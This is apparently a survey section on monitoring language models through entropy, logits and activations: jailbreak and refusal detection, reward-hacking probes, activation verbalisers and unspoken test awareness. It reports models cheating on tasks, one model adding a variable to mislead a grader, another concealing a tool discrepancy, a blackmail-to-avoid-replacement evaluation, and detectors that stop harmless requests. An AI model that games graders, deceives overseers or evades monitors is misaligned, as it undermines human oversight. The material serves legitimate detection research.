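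Measures related to entropy have the same weakness. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the training examples that models memorised most easily formed a distinct cluster with low perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes a detector of generated text that corrects for how predictable a text is in general. It divides the text's perplexity by a second measure, computed with two related models. The detector still classified three of 11 famous human texts as generated. Lower scores indicate generated text, and human texts average about 1, but the US Constitution scored 0.76.

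Low perplexity doesn't prove memorisation. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had a base model, Pythia 6.9B, continue excerpts from Wikipedia. They collected 4,701 runs of six tokens in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these runs appeared word for word in the training data, and 21% repeated part of the prompt. Besides authorship, low entropy or perplexity can also come from memorised text, repetition or stock phrases.

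Activations may help identify a model's own text when perplexity does not. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested whether models' own summaries of news articles could be distinguished from human ones. For Llama models, perplexity was not consistently better than chance unless the observer also had the prompt. Removing the prompt lowered the AUROC of a classifier on activations by at most 0.01. The human summaries were not famous texts, so this result does not resolve the problem of memorisation.

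### Asking the model who wrote a text

Asking Llama whether it wrote a text separates its own writing from memorised text better than measuring its entropy does. G. showed Llama short texts, asked whether it or someone else had written them, and recorded the probability of the answer "Me". This was 0.85 to 0.88 for Llama's own one-sentence summaries, sampled at temperatures up to 1, and near zero for memorised and other human text. But the probability was also high for summaries written by Llama's base model, so it seems to reflect whether Llama could have written a text more than whether it did. Each condition had only about 30 texts.

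A model's explicit judgement of whether it wrote a text may not depend on the same signals as its entropy. G. and Lindsey had Llama answer a question and then judge whether researchers had inserted the beginning of its answer. When they had, the probability of a correct verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. They then replaced the model's stored information about the question with that from a question matching the inserted topic, so that an opening about haggis, for example, now fitted the request. The probability of reporting an insertion fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The part of the change in stored information along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

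On the summaries, steering along an entropy direction did affect the verdict, moving the probability of "Me" from about 0.99 to 0.05 regardless of who had written the text. The effect came mainly from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's own tokens never made Llama claim human text as its own. Llama may use different information for the two tasks, since one asks about a text in the user's message and the other about the model's current answer.

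Verbal reports from newer models are also unreliable. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' answers to questions about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text was, and raised no false alarms. A more pointed question increased detection to 95% for inserted reasoning. In longer coding transcripts, some of the apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had added. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding transcript, including most of the successful ones it had written itself.

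### Comparing one persona with another

Entropy is more informative when an observer compares two readings of the same text. In G.'s study, Llama summarised 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, from a librarian to a dragon. For each persona p, G. calculated

gap = H(default reads p's text) − H(p reads p's text)

where H is the mean entropy over the summary. A large gap means that the text is much easier to predict for the persona that wrote it than for the default assistant. The larger the gap, the less likely Llama was to claim the text when it had no persona prompt (correlation −0.81).

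Distances between hidden states worked slightly better. G. averaged the layer 5 states under each persona's system prompt and measured how far each average lay from the default. Personas farther from the default tended to have a lower probability of "Me" (correlation −0.88). The probability was 0.05 for the pirate but 0.89 for the librarian, about the same as for the assistant's own summaries. So these judgements distinguish the default from distinctive personas but not from similar ones.

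Comparing two non-default personas is harder because their judgements aren't symmetrical. When Llama played a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. A distance between personas is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. For distinctive personas, the best predictor was how much easier the text was for the current persona than for the default assistant, whoever had written it. G. tried 22 other personas as the point of comparison, and the default was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. However, for personas left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was only 0.47.

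An operator who suspects a particular role could measure a response's surprisal twice, once under that role's prompt and once under the default. G. did this with answers written in the roles of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. Over the first 20 tokens, mean surprisal was two to three times higher under the default prompt. The ratio was smaller by token 80, because pirate speech early in a response makes later pirate speech more probable. The opening of a response is therefore the best place to look, and averaging over a long answer would hide much of the difference.

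### Persona vectors

Each persona vector measures one trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Zeng, Emami and Choi applied it to 53 traits in two open models in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). For each trait, they took the average hidden state of responses prompted to show the trait and subtracted the average for responses prompted to avoid it. Martorell and Bianchi built their happiness probe in much the same way.

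Zeng and colleagues tested their vectors by steering. In Qwen3-8B, adding the corresponding vector strengthened 28 traits, including sycophancy and exaggeration. Another 24 were already strong without steering, including all nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness. One trait did not respond. When a trait is already strong without steering, its vector is mainly useful to an operator for noticing when the trait is absent.

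The method fails when a model won't produce the contrasting examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character, so there were no positive responses to average. Zeng and colleagues got around this by taking the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. Steering shows that a direction can produce a trait, but not how accurately the direction measures that trait in ordinary conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect changes in character after fine-tuning, which is some evidence that the vectors can also be used for monitoring.

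### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other personas in general. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model removed responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the rest into one vector per role, and defined the axis as

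a = mean default state − mean of the role vectors

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the default averaged (4, 1) and the roles (1, 1). The axis would be (3, 0), so only the first number would matter. A response at (2, 5) would lie a third of the way along it from the average role to the default.

In all three models tested (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the axis was close to the direction along which the roles varied most. Consultants and reviewers were near the default end, while ghosts and bards were near the other. Personas therefore differ most in how much they resemble the assistant, at least among the roles that Lu and colleagues chose.

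Any detector built from persona prompts could be responding to the prompt instead of the role, because the instruction stays in the context while the model answers. One way to check is to put a role in the system prompt and have the user ask for a plain answer. If the model gives one, a detector of the role being played should report the default role.

Lu and colleagues' tests of drift avoid this problem because the tested models had no system prompt. Other models played the users in 100 conversations, each up to 15 turns long, on each of four subjects. The hidden states stayed near the default end during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the AI's own nature. This happened in all three tested models and with all three simulated users.

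Someone who saw only the text could predict much of a response's position on the axis. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous response, so a response's position depends mostly on what the user has just asked.

The axis measures how far a model is from its default but not which role it has taken on. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request in the next turn. The first response's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers, with absolute coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Persona vectors for particular traits could help tell such roles apart.

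Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a further distinction between playing a character and writing about one. They studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features. In the middle layer they studied, 44 features were common to the default assistant and four roleplay personas, but only seven were common to the assistant and characters in stories. Features that made the model act like an assistant remained active in roleplay, but none were active in stories at the two later layers. This last result is tentative because there were only five such features in the middle layer and two in the later one.

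Another group of features separated immersed roleplay and storytelling from the assistant's usual detachment. These features sometimes activated without a role prompt when a user expressed strong emotion, which fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations.

The axis also varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise doesn't explain most of the difference, though nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts. Against a threshold set on English data, the average default state was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. An alarm at that threshold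 would wrongly flag a typical ordinary answer in any of those languages as a departure from the assistant persona.

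## Detecting jailbreaks, cheating and test awareness during a response

Unlike a role, a condition may begin and end within a single response. A model may begin to refuse a harmful request and then comply, or write most of a program as asked and then fake the last test. It may also begin to represent the conversation as a likely test partway through. A detector is most useful if it flags these conditions before the response ends.

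### Entropy trends in the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, try to detect jailbreaks before the model writes anything. They apply the logit lens to every prompt token at eight evenly spaced layers, which gives eight sequences of entropies from one forward pass.

They summarise each sequence with static and dynamic features. Static features, such as the mean and the maximum, ignore the order of the tokens. Dynamic features measure whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. One of them, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Another, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of tokens:

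τ = (pairs where the later entropy is higher − pairs where it is lower) / all pairs

Suppose four tokens have entropies of 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 1.9 nats. Entropy falls in two of the three steps, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. The later entropy is lower in five of the six pairs, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Reversing the order would leave the mean unchanged but make τ +0.67.

The trend for harmful prompts was downward in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues call their method training-free because it fits no classifier, but applying it to a new model requires labelled prompts to find the trend's direction. The table gives the AUROC of monotonicity about 69% of the way through each network.

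| Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 |
| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 |
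| JailbreakBench | HarmBench | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.447 |
| JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 0.090 | 0.123 | 0.391 |

Kendall's τ varied less between models. Its average over the first six rows was 0.798 for Llama, 0.752 for Qwen and 0.796 for Gemma.

The harmless JailbreakBench prompts touch on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the poor results on these prompts to their resemblance to harmful ones. But resemblance alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.09 means the score separates the two sets well but in the wrong direction, so it probably measures something other than harm.

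Prompt length is one possible explanation. Shim's decay curves show that a model's entropy tends to fall as it reads more context, and the first few tokens make up a larger part of a short prompt. The JailbreakBench prompts are short, mostly single sentences. But length would not explain the upward trend in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length, topic and perplexity as future work.

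The harmful sets also contain mostly plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and the study did not check whether the models complied. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without safety training, so their entropy trends can't come from a learned tendency to refuse.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in trends rather than overall levels, and in the middle layers rather than the last. Their full results only partly support this. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six pairings with UltraChat and WildJailbreak.

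| Model and feature | About 12% depth | About 40% | About 69% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, monotonicity | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| Llama, mean entropy | 0.687 | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.912 |
| Qwen, monotonicity | 0.707 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Qwen, mean entropy | 0.598 | 0.703 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
| Gemma, monotonicity | 0.590 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Gemma, mean entropy | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

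These averages appear to use whichever direction worked better for each pairing, which inflates the scores of the weaker features but should affect the high scores much less. With a fixed direction, Gemma's monotonicity at the last layer scores 0.567. In Llama and Qwen, the plain mean of the last layer's entropies scores close to the best trend feature, and an observer with full next-token distributions for the prompt could compute it without any activations. In Gemma, the highest single entropy in the prompt reached a score of 0.86 in some layers, above every trend feature.

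### Tracking refusal token by token

A detector that reads only the prompt cannot tell whether an attack will succeed. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow the response itself with a method called Temporal Logit Observability. They wrote a list of 21 words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". Before each token t, they compute

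Sₜ = mean of the 10 highest compliance logits − mean of the 10 highest refusal logits

This margin is like the gap between YES and NO in the logic test, except that it compares two lists of tokens instead of two single words. If the two means are 12 and 9.5, the margin is 2.5, and a typical compliance token is about 12 times as probable as a typical refusal token.

The tests covered four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three types of attack: a conversation over several turns, an appended string of text, and a fictional framing. Each combination of model and attack had 60 harmful requests, giving 720 responses. A separate safety model classified 39.6% of the attacks as successful.

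When an attack failed, refusal words usually overtook compliance words early in the response. In one example on Mistral 7B, this happened at token 5 in a failed attack and at token 42 in a successful one on the same question. The token at which it happened predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.784 over all 720 responses, compared with 0.748 for a simple check for refusal keywords. The average margin between refusal and compliance words over the first five tokens reached 0.771, so those tokens already contain much of the information needed to predict success.

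Part of the crossing time's score comes from differences between models and attacks. When Park and colleagues scored each of the 12 model-attack combinations separately, the crossing time averaged 0.679, below the keyword check's 0.702. The mean margin over the whole response scored higher, at 0.750, but it is available only once the response is complete.

The labels also limit how well any detector can score. Two of the researchers reviewed 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed, and classed 108 as ambiguous. On the other 132, the safety model agreed with them 77% of the time.

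Park and colleagues also use the margin to compare attacks that succeed equally often. For each combination of model and attack, they calculate

relative position = (successful mean − harmful mean) / (harmless mean − harmful mean)

Here the harmful mean covers all harmful requests, whether or not the attack succeeded, and the harmless mean covers harmless requests in the same attack format. A relative position of 0 means successful attacks look like harmful requests, and 1 means they look like harmless ones. The fictional framing succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen. During the response, the relative position was 0.84 on Llama and 0.31 on Qwen.

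The measure shrinks as attacks succeed more often, because the successful attacks then make up most of the harmful mean. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks. The comparison with Qwen is also doubtful because the word lists work poorly on that model.

### Stopping a response early

Park and colleagues based a rule on the crossing time. If refusal words have not overtaken compliance words within the first five tokens, the system stops the response and substitutes a standard refusal. This rule cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and blocked none of the plain harmless requests.

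However, the rule stopped 46.0% of harmless requests that used the same format as an attack. A stricter version also required the margin before the first token to be below a fixed value. It stopped 12.6% of these requests, but lowered the attacks' success rate by only 17.1 percentage points, to 22.5%.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. The rule blocked none of the successful multi-turn attacks on any of the four models. On Mistral, it reduced the success rate of appended strings only from 56.7% to 53.3%. In the other seven combinations of attack and model, the success rate fell to between 0% and 11.7%.

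In every successful multi-turn attack, then, refusal words had overtaken compliance words within five tokens. The same must have happened in the plain harmless answers, or the rule would have stopped them, so an early crossing is not reliable evidence of refusal. The compliance list contains many words that open an answer, so the margin may fall because the opening is over. The rule may partly detect attacks that make the model write an unusually long opening of this kind.

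Few outsiders could apply the method, because it needs logits for specific words. Park and colleagues simulated a service that returns the top 20 logprobs per token and found that only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens appeared in that list. In this simulation, the sign of the margin matched the true sign only 52% to 58% of the time.

### What activations add to logits

To check whether the margin reflects an internal tendency to refuse, Park and colleagues compared it with hidden states halfway through each network. They defined a refusal direction as the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and measured how far each response's hidden states lay along it. The correlation should be negative, with lower margins for responses further along the refusal direction.

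The correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations. It was strong in Llama (−0.70 to −0.79) and weaker in Mistral (−0.14 to −0.46) and Gemma (−0.21 to −0.38). Both positive correlations were in Qwen, at +0.17 for the fictional framing and +0.33 for multi-turn conversations. Qwen's correlation for appended strings was −0.31.

The next table shows how well logits and activations predicted whether an attack would succeed. The trained probe learned from labelled successes and failures, but the margin and the refusal direction did not use those labels.

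| Signal (AUROC) | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, first five tokens | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| Refusal direction, first five tokens | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Trained probe, first five tokens | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 |
| Margin, whole response | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 |
| Refusal direction, whole response | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 |
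| Trained probe, whole response | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.804 |

Activations add nothing on Llama, where the margin alone does better. On Gemma they help mainly in the first five tokens, when an alarm is most useful. On Mistral they also help in the first five tokens, but they help most over the whole response. Some of the trained probe's advantage may come from training rather than from the activations. A classifier trained on 13 features of the margin raised the AUROC over all 720 responses from 0.784 to 0.826. LOS-Net similarly gained from learning on full sequences of probabilities.

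Park and colleagues attribute the failure on Qwen to their fixed word lists, but the table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In the first five tokens, the refusal direction is hardly better than the margin, although it uses no words. The trained probe finds a signal there, so Qwen's hidden states contain early information about the outcome that neither the word lists nor a simple contrast between harmful and harmless prompts captures. To use this information, an operator would probably need labelled examples from Qwen itself.

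### Cheating on tasks

Refusals can be recognised by their wording, but a model that cheats on a task may write nothing unusual. Reward hacking is cheating that satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for software agents. Examples include copying solutions from memory against instructions and reasoning about hidden tests. These rates depend on how broadly one defines cheating, since a model can think about hidden tests and still solve the problem honestly.

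Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, looked for a direction in the hidden states that accompanies this behaviour. It computed the difference between average hidden states on simple, artificial code examples, then built probes to detect this signal during longer tasks. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most. One was about designing processors to do well on speed tests rather than in use, and another was about a system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

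These passages support the interpretation, but they also suggest a possible source of false alarms. They discuss cheating but aren't examples of it, so a model that explains reward hacking to a student might activate the same direction. Honest discussions of cheating would be a useful test set, as harmless requests on sensitive subjects were for the entropy detector.

Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and that the probes also work well outside their training data. Researchers need a label that depends on neither monitor to tell whether a case that only the probes flag is a real detection or a false alarm. In settings where cheating is rarer than on these benchmarks, a larger share of any monitor's alarms would be false.

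Labels for this task are hard to get because someone has to judge long stretches of code. In *hacktrace* (2026), which studies detection during code generation, GPT-5.4 judged the attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro served as an independent comparison on some earlier data, and a human audited the labels. The human made the final decisions but used a language model to help read the code, so the audit may share some of the models' mistakes.

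Labelling whole models takes less work than labelling individual responses. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained only on ordinary instructions and the other only on examples of reward hacking. The monitor was then tested on versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

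This design confounds the condition with the model version. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in hidden states even on unrelated text, so the monitor could do well by detecting how much hacking data a version was trained on. A stronger test would compare honest and dishonest responses from the same version.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the condition its builders chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method from Anthropic, which uses two helper models, both made from copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser receives one hidden state and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. The monitored model stays unchanged.

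Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / total variance)

A reconstructor that always returned the average hidden state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before this stage, the verbaliser and reconstructor were first trained on ordinary summaries of text. Without it, the verbaliser sometimes produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use.

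This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, because no comparable check exists for claims about what the model suspects.

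They therefore look for other evidence in each case. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its hidden states mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, which suggests that the descriptions captured information the model was using.

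The method can also show when a condition appears. In another case, Opus 4.6 had worked out the correct answer to a sum, 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The method's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

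During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions pointed to reasoning about cheating that did not appear in the model's visible output. The model had been told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader.

### Test awareness the model doesn't mention

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, and it is not obvious whether this makes the model look better or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about the evaluation itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Judging such models by the tests alone would make them look worse than they are.

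Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, described the hidden state at each one, and had a language model check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a response as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand, and their judgements matched the language model's on 97% of them.

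By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this as the approximate background rate, but with only 50 conversations, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. Small errors also add up, because a single description is enough to count a response as aware. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware, so results only slightly above 5% are weak evidence of test awareness.

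Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this belief:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Real conversations instead of evaluations | Generally less measured awareness |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test", on six evaluations | More or less awareness, as expected, on all six |
| More realistic prompts, on 11 evaluations | Equal or less awareness on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

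The measure changed as expected even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. But each result could instead reflect recognition of a benchmark's format, which a model could have without concluding that someone is testing it. The verbaliser is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may know the format of common benchmarks. Some descriptions that counted as aware only named the benchmark, and real conversations and more realistic prompts lack the familiar format.

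Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it artificially adds the idea of a test to the hidden states. It therefore shows that the descriptions respond to such a signal, but not that the signal was there without steering. Together, the three results are reasonable evidence that the method detects something related to test awareness. They do not show that a measured rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

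In the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness. A text monitor would have caught these cases easily, so the two methods complement each other.

Reading more tokens would take a lot of compute. Each description can be almost 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 2,000-token response could take up to a million tokens. A probe needs only a weighted sum at each token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that probes might also detect unspoken awareness. The model could also be asked afterwards whether it was in a test, but the question may prompt it to notice clues it had missed while answering, and its reply may not be honest.

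### Use in practice

Developers combine these signals with other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic in stages. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally human staff. Probes take little compute, so they suit the first stage, which has to cover the most traffic.

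Interest in activations is growing partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

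## Whether the separation carries over to other tasks, models and versions

A company that builds a monitor for one model will probably also want to use it on new tasks, other models and later versions. Often only the method carries over, so the company has to collect new labelled examples and refit the detector. A detector that works unchanged, with the same direction and threshold, is more useful and much rarer. Separately, if two reasonable measures of a model's caution disagree, at least one of them is measuring something else. A detector can pass a test of transfer across tasks, models or versions, or of agreement between measures, and still fail the others.

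### Estimating accuracy on new tasks

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimate a model's accuracy on a task where no answers have been marked. They compute the entropy at each token from the top 20 logprobs and reduce each response to 17 features. Ten describe how the entropies vary over the response: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five quantiles and two measures of shape. The other seven are the sum of the entropies and six scores based on the tokens the model chose. Only 14 of the 17 features are distinct, because three of those six scores are versions of mean surprisal and two are versions of the maximum.

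A small classifier learns from marked benchmarks to turn the features of a response x into a probability P(x) that it is correct. The estimated accuracy on a new task is the average over its n responses:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ P(xᵢ)

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten maths and science benchmarks. They trained on every set of one to four benchmarks, tested on the rest, and varied the classifier and the features, which gave more than 160,000 configurations. For their main results, they chose two training pairs in advance. One combines an easy benchmark (GSM8K) with a hard one (OlympiadBench), and the other has two of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). In the table, the error is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, and r is the correlation between them.

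| Model | Error, easy and hard | r, easy and hard | Error, two medium | r, judged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
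| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

With the easy and hard pair, the correlation (r) was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models. Each correlation uses only eight held-out benchmarks, so a measured 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.98.

Changing the training benchmarks moved the typical error by 0.10 to 0.15, while changing the classifier or its features moved it by less than 0.04. The error was lowest when the model had answered roughly 40% to 65% of the training questions correctly, presumably because the training data then included plenty of both successes and failures. The easy and hard pair was the best of all 45 pairs, with a median error of 0.09, and a pair of hard benchmarks (GPQA and LiveMathBench) was the worst, at 0.26. Training on less well-suited labelled data should therefore give larger errors than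 those in the first column.

A much simpler method did at least as well. It uses one feature, the highest entropy in the response, and calculates the share of responses on the good side of a fitted threshold. Its median error over all training sets was 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the classifier in its main configuration.

The last column of the table comes from a harder test, on 1,300 turns from real users' conversations in 11 categories. GPT-5.4 Mini rated every response from 1 to 10. For each category, the classifier trained on the other ten and then predicted the average rating. Predicted and actual ratings were associated for four models, but for the other five, the confidence intervals included zero. Good benchmark results did not predict which models would do well on this test, since Ministral 3 3B went from 0.98 on the benchmarks to −0.22 here.

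Response length doesn't explain the four successes. Length alone gave an r of 0.75 for Llama but at most 0.37 for the other three, and adding it to the entropy features changed r by no more than 0.01. The kind of task may be a better explanation. On the benchmarks, wrong answers tended to have higher entropy, but in the conversations, the published correlations between mean entropy and rating are positive for all four models, from 0.78 to 0.94. Taken at face value, this means that categories with higher entropy got better ratings. This could happen if small models are good at creative writing, where many next words are possible, and worse at code, where few are. The classifier could then predict ratings from the kind of request alone. Predicting ratings within a single category would show whether it also detects quality.

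### Why averages work when single responses don't

On the benchmarks, the estimates were sometimes accurate even when the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Across model-benchmark pairs, the AUROC for single responses explained less than 10% of the variation in the error of the average.

As an extreme example, suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and a classifier gives every answer to an easy question a 0.8 probability of being correct and every answer to a hard one 0.4. The classifier predicts the average accuracy on each set exactly, but its AUROC within each set is 0.5 because all the scores are tied.

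Averaging many predictions reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the errors of single predictions are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 1,000 predictions has a standard deviation of 0.013. But if an unfamiliar subject raises every prediction by 0.1, the average will be 0.1 too high however many responses it includes, so more traffic can't make up for badly chosen training data.

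Averaging helps with a whole model or version, but not with a condition that affects few responses. If only one response in a hundred comes from a jailbreak, the average will barely change.

### Other languages and datasets

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer on single responses. Their detector looks for false answers using statistics of the highest and lowest token probabilities and measures of how much a model's hidden states and attention patterns change between layers. They trained it on English questions from TruthfulQA, on an Arabic translation of them, or on HalluScore, a separate set of questions written for Arabic. GPT-4o judged which answers were false. The table gives the AUROC for six models.

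| Training data → test data | ALLaM 7B | SILMA 9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.698 | 0.829 |
| Arabic → English | 0.573 | 0.439 | 0.660 | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| English → Arabic | 0.507 | 0.433 | 0.780 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.734 |
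| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.444 | 0.744 | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.636 | 0.632 | 0.570 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.865 |

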